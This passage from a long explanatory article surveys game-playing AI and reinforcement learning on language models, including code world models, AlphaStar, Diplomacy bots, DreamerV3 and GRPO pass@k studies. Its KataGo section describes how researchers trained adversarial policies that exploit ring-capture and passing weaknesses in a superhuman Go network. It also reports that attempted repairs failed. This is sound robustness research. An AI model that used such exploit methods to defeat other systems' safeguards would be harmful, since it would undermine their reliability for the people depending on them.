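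The mistake matters for play. Where the threat was false, the move left its player with an average winning chance of about 5%, compared with 49% for a better move elsewhere. The model seldom chose clearly between the two, but when it did, it picked the better move only 19.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues tested only one model, and their fine-tuning may have caused some of its errors.

### Letting the model write the rules as code

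A language model can also let a program choose the moves. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a game's rules and the records of five games.

1. The model wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, work out the position after a move, recognise the end of the game and score the result. Together these form a code world model.
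2. The system tested the functions against the recorded games and sent any errors back to the model, which corrected its code until every test passed or it had used up its attempts.
3. Monte Carlo tree search used the finished code to look ahead, with 1,000 simulations per move. It judged new positions by ten random playouts, or by a value function that the model had also written as code.

Nobody can test a value function against a record of correct values, so the model wrote several and the system kept the one that won a tournament. The chosen function improved play in two games and made no noticeable difference in the others.

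This system was tested on ten games, four of them newly invented. In nine, it beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves itself. In the five games without hidden information, it played about as well as a search that used the true rules. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that a similar system won 29–1 at Connect Four against the language model that had written its code, and that all the paper's experiments cost about $2 in total. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to smaller models.

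The weak point of this approach is that the model does not always write correct code. After 500 calls to the model, Lehrach and colleagues' system still had not learned the rules of gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase. Murphy, who worked on the same project, said that reliable code was also hard to get for more complex text games. For those, the model chose the moves itself and wrote only a function that checks whether a proposed move is legal. With this check, every move Gemini 2.5 Flash made in 145 games was legal, and it did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in matches at nine of 16 two-player games.

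### Whether building an engine counts as solving Go

Lehrach and colleagues did not include Go among their ten games, but its rules are short enough to write as code. A language model could then choose moves by tree search with random playouts, which is roughly how the programs before AlphaGo played. To play better than that, it would need a better way to judge positions, such as a program that learns to judge them from games, like the one Claude helped Jang build.

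If the aim is to find strong moves, a model that builds such an engine has solved the problem. Mathematicians generally accept proofs in which a computer program checked some of the cases, and the same standard should apply to an AI that writes its own tools. A text-trained model can therefore be enough as a starting point, even for a problem that requires learned value estimates.

But this does not show that value estimates are unnecessary, because the engine would have learned them from play. Its success would support the view that Go is best solved that way, but it would refute the idea that the AI we start with has to be built like AlphaGo.

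A model that builds a Go engine today would also be relying heavily on published work, since AlphaGo Zero's method and KataGo's code are both public. A harder test would be to train a model only on text written before AlphaGo and see whether it invents the method.

An engine also needs something to practise on. A model can write a fast, exact simulator for Go, and for a theorem it can use an existing proof checker. It cannot write an accurate simulator of a new drug's effects on patients if nobody yet understands those effects, and an engine trained on an inaccurate one would learn to choose drugs that do well in the simulator, even if they don't help patients.

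## Where self-play fails or needs human data

A program that practises on an exact simulator of Go can still learn badly wrong value estimates. KataGo, which learned through self-play, is far stronger than any person. But in 2022 researchers built a program that beat KataGo in almost every game, even though a novice could beat that program.

### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Their method was close to AlphaGo Zero's, with two main changes.

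- The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves.
- When the adversary's search looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run this network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

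The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the Tromp–Taylor count favoured the adversary. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the outcome, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired version, found a more serious weakness. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a few of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network predicts with over 99% confidence that KataGo will win. Often the prediction drops sharply only one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer save the ring.

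| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Running 10 million simulations takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search helps, but not enough to make up for the wrong estimates the search starts from.

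Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, shows it losing by 65.5 and 36.5 points to Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* describes him as one level below the top amateur ranking. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program's points elsewhere outweighed the capture. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional would beat anyone.

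### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions with such rings. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games to an updated KataGo that used only 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move.

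Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after more training and tried two others.

**More training on ring positions did not stop ring attacks.** By December 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that a new ring attack still won 65% of games at 4,096 simulations and 27% at 65,536. KataGo's developer added positions from the new attacks to its training, but another adversary then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations.

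Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness. KataGo sometimes gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot recapture, because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position. An adversary that used this "gift attack" won 91% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations, but it won less often when KataGo searched more.

Over nine rounds of attack and defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against the last KataGo at 65,536 simulations. A new adversary from outside these rounds, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for KataGo, won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.

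KataGo's network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, which might make it hard to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a different kind of network, a transformer. It reached professional strength but lost 78% of games to a ring attack, even with 65,536 simulations per move.

All three defences made attacks harder, but none stopped them. Human players find the different ring attacks similar and about equally easy to defend against, but the networks learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. The transformer's failure made self-play a more likely cause, though Tseng and colleagues could not rule out a weakness of neural networks in general.

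### Why self-play left the error in place

A value estimate learned through self-play predicts the outcome of games between copies of the same program. Suppose White has a ring of stones that Black could capture with the right 20 moves. If their shared network rates the ring as safe, Black does not attack it and White does not defend it. White goes on to win, which confirms the estimate even though it is wrong against anyone who attacks the ring.

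Game results correct mistakes in AlphaGo's value network only when the opponent can exploit them, and in self-play the opponent makes the same mistakes. This weakens the contrast between the value network and a reward model trained on people's opinions.

Training also does little to correct errors in rare positions. Suppose one training position in 100,000 contains a ring in danger, and the network predicts 0.98 for a player who goes on to lose. The squared error is (−1 − 0.98)² ≈ 3.9, close to the maximum of 4, but it adds only 0.00004 to the average over all positions. The network can therefore have a very low average error without learning to judge rings.

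In theory, idealised self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Go programs cannot come close to this ideal because they can visit only a tiny fraction of the game's positions.

Human games would probably not have fixed the problem either. Go players had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. Wang and colleagues exposed the error with an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, and that opponent also learned by trial and error, using its own value estimates and tree search. So the attacks are a reason to distrust value estimates in unfamiliar positions, but they do not show that imitating people would work better.

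### StarCraft II

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that there are about 10^26 possible choices at each step. A game takes thousands of actions.

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. This alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning it was better than 99.8%, so starting from human games did not limit it to the level it reached by imitation.

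AlphaStar also used human data during the reinforcement learning. It paid a penalty when its choices moved away from those of the imitating policy, and it sometimes earned a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order of the first 20 buildings and units. Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each use of human data contributed:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
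| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human strategies | 1,540 |

When trained without human games, AlphaStar rated below the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent, which has a rating of 418 on a scale where a player that never acts has 0. These tests used one map and limited training, so they do not show that learning from scratch would always fail.

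Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a program that has learned to fight with ground units. When it first builds aircraft, it does worse because it uses them badly. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to carry out a precise sequence of thousands of steps by chance. This may also be why reinforcement learning added only 84 points when human games supplied just the starting point, but 464 when the penalty kept the program using human strategies.

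Self-play has another problem in StarCraft, where strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. A program that trains only against its latest version can cycle through these strategies without improving. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league of almost 900 saved players. Some of them, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main players or in the league as a whole. Adding exploiters raised the main players' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

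AlphaStar's exploiters targeted its weaknesses during training, as Wang and colleagues' adversary targeted KataGo's after training. The exploiters may not have removed every weakness, and human opponents could have missed those that remained because they did not know they were facing AlphaStar and could not practise against it.

Accurate value estimates also mattered a great deal for AlphaStar, even though it used no tree search and needed its value function only in training. That function received information about both sides' units, while the policy received only its own side's view. When Vinyals and colleagues hid the opponent's information from the value function, AlphaStar's average win rate in a test against fixed opponents fell from 82% to 22%.

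### Diplomacy

AlphaStar needed human games to find good strategies. In the board game Diplomacy, a program also needs them to understand the other players.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all reveal their orders at the same time. An army can support another player's attack, but only if the order to support exactly matches the order to attack. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk, so they must cooperate by anticipating each other's orders.

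In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without human data. Like AlphaZero, it learned a policy and a value function from self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it scored 87% over 26 games against top human players. Like KataGo, it had weaknesses, and a program trained to exploit it won about 90% of their games.

With seven players, DORA's strength depended on the other players. If all seven play equally well, each should average a score of 1/7, or about 14.3%.

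| One player | Six copies of | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, trained on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA, trained separately | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | The first DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did very badly among DORAs, and two DORAs trained in the same way each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each training run probably settles on its own conventions. These work well among players who share them, but more self-play would not lead a program to human conventions, just as programs that invented their own language would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

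A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, described Diplodocus, which learns through self-play while staying close to human play. They first trained a policy *τ* to imitate people. In self-play, each player then chooses a policy *π* that maximises

u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here *u* is the expected score, *KL* measures how far *π* is from the human policy, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. After a long enough search, the probability of an action *a* is proportional to τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ), where *Q(a)* is its estimated value.

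For example, suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but B's estimated value is 0.1 higher. With *λ* at 0.1, the program plays B about 23% of the time. With *λ* at 0.01, it plays B more than 99.9% of the time. If the two orders have equal values, it plays each as often as people do, as a player needs to when the choice is only a matter of convention. Diplodocus uses a range of *λ* values to predict the other players and a small value to choose its own orders.

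The researchers entered four programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA was large.

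Starting from human games was not enough here either. A program that began by imitating people drifted away from human conventions as it trained by ordinary self-play. It scored 15% against a mixed group of other programs, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for Diplodocus.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which the player explores a randomly generated world, gathers materials and makes tools. To get a diamond, a player has to obtain 12 items in sequence, including an iron pickaxe, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. An earlier program from OpenAI, VPT, learned to get diamonds by imitating people and then through reinforcement learning, using 720 GPUs for nine days.

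Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, did it without human examples, on one GPU in nine days. Their program, DreamerV3, has no opponent in Minecraft, so it learns from its own experience but not from self-play. It consists of three networks that train together:

- a world model, which predicts what the program will see next and what reward it will get for a given action;
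- a critic, which estimates the value of each predicted situation;
- an actor, which chooses the actions.

The actor and critic train on 16-step sequences that the world model generates. The critic's estimates substitute for the rewards that would come after the sixteenth step, much as later estimates did in TD-Gammon and MuZero. When playing the actual game, the actor chooses its moves without looking ahead.

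Every DreamerV3 program the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of playing time. Several other reinforcement learning methods got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

The researchers made the task easier. They simplified block breaking, which normally requires holding down a key for a long time, and they rewarded the program for items along the way instead of only for the diamond. These intermediate rewards were essential because DreamerV3 multiplies the value of a future reward by 0.997 for every step of delay. A reward 1,000 steps away, or 50 seconds of play, counts for only about 5% of its full value, and a diamond 20 minutes away would have almost no influence on the first moves.

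DreamerV3 uses learned value estimates, but in tests on 14 other tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that its performance depended mostly on training its world model to reconstruct what the program saw, and less on training it to predict rewards and values. Language models similarly learn much of what they know by predicting their data.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, does use human data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it only on recordings of people playing Minecraft. It learned a simulator from the recordings, imitated the players' actions, and then improved through reinforcement learning inside the simulator, with a value function and a penalty for moving away from the imitating policy. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft requires more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first program to do it without playing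 the game during training. The researchers designed the test with robots in mind, because practising in the real world with a half-trained robot can be slow and dangerous.

### When a system can learn without human data

The first condition is that early, nearly random attempts lead to some reward and that small improvements lead to more. In Go, a slightly better move can help at once, and in Minecraft the early items gave the program a sign of progress. Self-play in StarCraft guarantees a winner, but that is not enough, because many good strategies help only after thousands of correct steps.

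Better exploration can sometimes replace human examples. In one Diplomacy position, only two of Austria's possible sets of orders counter France's plan, and a random choice would find one about once in a million tries. DORA makes small changes to orders that already look good, which raised its rating in the two-player game from 927 to 1,023.

A system also needs human data if its success depends on human conventions, as it does in seven-player Diplomacy and in any task that involves talking to people. Success in Go does not depend on them, because a winning move wins whether or not a person would have played it.

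The third condition is a fast and accurate simulator. AlphaStar ran 16,000 games at once for each player in training, and DreamerV3 needed weeks of playing time. No such simulator exists for most work in the physical world. Dreamer 4 learned a simulator from recordings, but learned simulators are reliable only for situations similar to those in their data.

Go meets all three conditions, yet KataGo still misjudged rings. When a problem meets these conditions, a system can probably become strong without human data, but some of its value estimates may still be wrong.

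Formal mathematics meets the last two conditions, since a proof checker is fast and accepts any valid proof, however strange it looks to people. Hard theorems fail the first condition, so a system needs another source of early successes, such as human proofs or easier problems it sets itself.

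## Experiments on whether language models go beyond their human text

A model trained on human text already solves some problems on its first attempts, so it has the early successes that trial and error needs. Developers then train it further on problems whose answers a computer can check. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model to solve problems that were beyond it or only makes it reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

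### Training on checked answers

Most of the experiments use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which needs no learned value estimates.

1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts, often eight.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. It does not check the reasoning.
3. Each attempt gets a score, (r − average) / standard deviation, where *r* is its own reward and the average and standard deviation come from the whole group.
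4. Training makes every token of the attempts with positive scores more likely and every token of the others less likely.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts score +1.73 each and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model solves a problem only once in 1,000 tries, all eight attempts fail more than 99% of the time.

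### What pass@k can show

Researchers measure the effect of this training with pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single try succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, 256 tries include at least one success about 92% of the time. If training makes this rare success common by raising *p* to 0.5, pass@1 rises from 1% to 50%, while pass@256 rises only from 92% to almost 100%.

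Training can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of its tries. After training, it solves one of them in 90% of its tries and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

A low pass@k does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, point out that a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero, so the model would eventually produce any solution. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, we can conclude only that its chance of success per try is probably below about 0.3%.

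For hard problems, it matters how rare the successes were. If training raised a model's success rate from once in 10 billion tries to once in 1,000, the original model was already able to produce the solution, but only the trained model could find it in practice.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on checked answers. They tested several open models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try, but the original, or base, models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On a question set called Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the questions within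 128 tries than its trained version did.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems. On 821 other problems from the same collection, it scored as follows:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained models rarely solved problems that their base models did not. One base model solved 23 of the 30 questions on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, within the allowed tries. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not and failed four that the base model solved.

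Some of the decline in the table may come from training too long on too few problems. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps make about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the others, which suggests the model was partly memorising.

A model given hundreds of tries may also reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved in a set of school mathematics problems, and for five of six on the AIME. Their reading may have been generous, however. One of the two solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors that cancel, a sum that is 100 too low and a subtraction that is 100 too small. Programming tests, which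 are harder to pass by luck, showed the same pattern.

Yue and colleagues attribute the contrast with AlphaGo Zero to the number of possible texts, which is far larger than the number of possible moves in Go. A language model needs pretraining to find any rewards among so many texts, but pretraining also keeps its attempts close to what it already does. Attempts that stray further are usually nonsense and earn no reward. Six training algorithms, including one with a learned value function, gave similar results.

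Distillation did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1 solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many tries the two were given, so small size does not prevent this kind of gain. However, the new methods came from a stronger model, so the result doesn't show how the strongest model could improve.

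### Longer training and a few worked solutions

Nvidia researchers argued in ProRL (2025) that reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve if training continues long enough. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on varied tasks, penalising it for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself and periodically replacing that copy with a newer one. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems that its base model had failed even after many attempts.

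Four of ProRL's developers also worked on *The Invisible Leash*, which tested this claim question by question with up to 16,384 tries. On 3,404 questions, Wu and colleagues compared the second version of ProRL's model with its base model:

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both solved | 2,388 |
| Only the base model solved | 175 |
| Only the trained model solved | 48 |
| Neither solved | 793 |

Chance accounts for some of the gains and losses, since the same model would solve a slightly different set of questions if tested again. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and there were more than three times as many losses as gains.

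The results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL's model solved 96% of questions with one try, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved all of them within 2,048 tries. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL's model solved 28% with one try and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 tries the base model solved 40% and ProRL's model 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL's model stayed ahead at every number of tries tested. ProRL was therefore right that such gains can happen, but they were the exception among the tasks tested.

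Wu and colleagues also trained one base model in two ways on the same problems, by reinforcement learning and by imitating worked solutions. On Minerva, the reinforcement-learning model scored 41% with one try and the imitating model scored 36%. With 256 tries, the imitating model solved 67%, the base model 63% and the reinforcement-learning model 55%.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 tries, gave it a teacher's worked solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. This raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed a problem,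 the trained models solved 226.

These gains may be smaller than they look. In Cai and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B scored 0% on the 2025 AIME with one try and 12% with 256 tries. Another group let the model reason at length before answering, and it scored 67%. Cai and colleagues' test conditions seem to have kept the model far below its usual ability, so some of the gains from training may have been ability the model already had.

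### Learning to combine known skills

Another weakness of tests on existing problems is that nobody knows exactly what a model's pretraining data contained, so several groups have invented tasks in which they control what information the model has.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of functions that change a string of letters. One function might reverse the string, and another might shift each letter. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle pairs of functions it had not practised and longer chains than any in this training. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

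Practice on short chains can help with long ones because it makes each step more reliable. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a chain of eight steps in 0.4% of attempts. If practice on pairs raises the rate per step to 95%, the model completes the same chain 66% of the time. The model can start with problems it often solves and work up to ones it would otherwise never have solved.

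In a blog post on the same work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the pessimistic pass@k results hold only for tasks on which the base model already does well when given many tries. Such tasks leave little room for new successes. The objection is fair for some of the mathematics tests, on which base models scored above 90%, but not for those on which the models failed more often.

Other experiments agree that the model has to practise combinations.

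- In *OMEGA*, a set of mathematics tests from 2025, reinforcement learning on separate skills often brought models above 69% on each of them, but *OMEGA* (2025) reports that they did not reliably learn to use two skills together. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.
- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training on single operations with training on combined tasks and found the same difference. Learning the operations separately was not enough.
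- *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used Yuan and colleagues' string functions and found that reinforcement learning after supervised training substantially improved results on chains of different lengths.
- *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested chains of four functions. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3%. A model that first imitated examples of combined functions reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%, with half as much training in total.

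Combining known skills could be enough to find some new proofs. But the functions in these experiments are simple, and the researchers chose problems that combinations of those functions could solve. Only *OMEGA* tested for new kinds of strategy, and it found almost none.

### Finding new procedures

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task in which they could check every step. They made up rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They trained a small transformer on random sequences of these replacements and their reversals, then rewarded it for reducing a long word to a given letter within 256 tokens.

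On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took more than 256 tokens, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, it could replace "bae" with "a" in one step instead of applying the two rules above. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 tries.

The reward did not require each step to follow the rules, so the model could have invented false shortcuts. A second method, which trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts, produced many of these. It copied everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that had not prevented success. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, so it makes an invalid step less likely if that step is more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

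Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model, Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. They gave the logical operations made-up names so that the model could not recall textbook shortcuts. At four increasing levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 tries, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. The trained model also learned a simplification that nobody had shown it and that the training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases.

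This is the best evidence here that outcome checks can teach a model procedures it effectively lacked. It depends on the length limit, though, because with more tokens the pretrained model might have solved the same problems one rule at a time. The shortcuts also built on pretraining, and models whose pretraining rarely included several reductions in a row never reliably developed them.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion. Its models did arithmetic with 11 numbers whose names had been scrambled. Some problems required finding the result of a series of steps, which is easiest working forwards. Others gave the result and required finding the starting number, which is easiest working backwards. A model trained on examples of both methods learned through reinforcement learning which to use, and solved at least 95% of longer problems.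 Models trained on only one method levelled off at about 60% or 50%, and none developed the other method.

Both results may be right. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, while the shortcuts in the letter task became common only after about 5,000. Steps are not strictly comparable across experiments, but a short run could easily miss a change that comes late. Also, the model could earn a reward on Abdulsalam and colleagues' harder problems only by using a shortcut, whereas in the arithmetic task a model could keep using the method it knew and still be right much of the time.

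### Self-play with invented problems

Reinforcement learning needs a supply of problems of the right difficulty. In Go, self-play provides one, because the opponent improves along with the program. Researchers create something similar for language models by giving the model two roles. A problem-setter writes problems, and a solver earns a reward for answering them correctly.

The setter's reward is harder to design. A setter rewarded whenever the solver fails could write impossible problems, and one rewarded whenever the solver succeeds could write trivial ones. The solver would learn nothing from either, because all its attempts would receive the same reward. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, describe the reward rules that two earlier systems used to address this. In both rules, *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed.

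- Absolute Zero (2025) rewards the setter with 1 − s, or with nothing if the solver never succeeds. A problem solved once in eight tries earns 0.875. Its problems are about Python programs, so running the code gives the right answer.
- R-Zero (2025) rewards the setter with 1 − 2|s − ½|, minus a penalty for repeating itself. Problems that the solver gets right half the time earn the most. R-Zero has no outside check and counts the solver's most common answer as correct.

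If R-Zero's solver usually makes the same mistake, the training reinforces it, much as KataGo's self-play confirmed its wrong judgement of rings of stones.

Yu and colleagues say both systems improve at first but often level off quickly and may then get worse. The setter drifts towards familiar kinds of problem, and the model's errors build on one another. Their system, R-Few, shows the setter up to five human examples at a time and adds human problems to the solver's training. The examples and problems came from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

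| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Self-play without human problems gave most of the improvement, and adding a little human data improved the results further. For the larger model, using 5% of the collection worked about as well as using all of it. Yu and colleagues took Absolute Zero's scores from another paper, so small differences from those scores mean little.

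In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the setter writes whole games and simulated tools as Python code, including the scoring rules. It also writes a hint for each, and part of its reward is how much the hint raises the solver's average score. This gain is small if the task is trivial, because the solver doesn't need the hint, or impossible, because the hint doesn't help. The larger part of the reward depends on difficulty and is highest when the solver wins 40% to 60% of the time.

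SPADE's training on games raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter model on eight tests from 50.2 to 58.3. Training on a fixed set of games written by people raised it to 53.0. Most of SPADE's improvement was on the four tests of puzzles similar to the training games, where scores rose by about 13 points on average. Scores on the four tests of mathematics, science and programming rose by about 3. Late in training, the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of the games, so most games were still too easy or too hard.

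SPADE's setter also relied on human writing. Before designing games, it read passages from 15,000 documents on mathematics and science. Its games scored 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them on a measure of variety that approaches 1 when every game is different. A score of 0.04 is roughly what 100 games would get if only four of them were different.

All these systems start from a model pretrained on human text, so they do not show that a language model can learn to reason from scratch. "Zero" in their names means that they use no human problems in the later training, whereas AlphaGo Zero used no human games at all. Their main results are average scores or scores from single attempts, so they do not show whether self-play increases the range of problems a model can solve when given many tries.

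### A test with the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed withholding much more knowledge from a system than the invented tasks do, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

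The test would avoid the main doubt about a model's discoveries today, that the idea may already be in its training text. It would also require more than a new combination of string functions. But much of the material for general relativity existed by 1911. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had already proposed that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. He had also predicted that the Sun bends starlight, though by half the amount in the finished theory.

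A system that learns by trial and error would need a reward, and the obvious ones are unreliable. For example, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allows. General relativity explains this exactly, but in 1894 Asaph Hall had matched the same figure by changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to about 2.00000016. A reward based on Mercury alone would have scored Hall's formula as highly as Einstein's theory. The starlight measurement that helped to decide the matter came in 1919, after the cut-off.

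The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, so a failure might only show that the model had too little training data. Later editions and editors' notes could reveal the answer, and the questions could too, because the people who write them know which ideas turned out to matter.

A success would be strong evidence against the claim that models cannot do better than the human examples they learn from. It would not show whether the system needed learned value estimates, unless researchers also trained a version without them. A test of whether a model trained on text from before AlphaGo could invent AlphaGo's method would be easier to judge, because the resulting program would clearly win or lose its games.

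## Experiments on whether language models need learned value estimates

Since 2024, several groups have directly tested whether language models need value estimates by training the same model with and without a critic, a network that learns to estimate how likely an unfinished answer is to end up correct. Others have tried to use AlphaGo's tree search with language models, or to train them on the results of a search.

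### Dividing the credit among thousands of tokens

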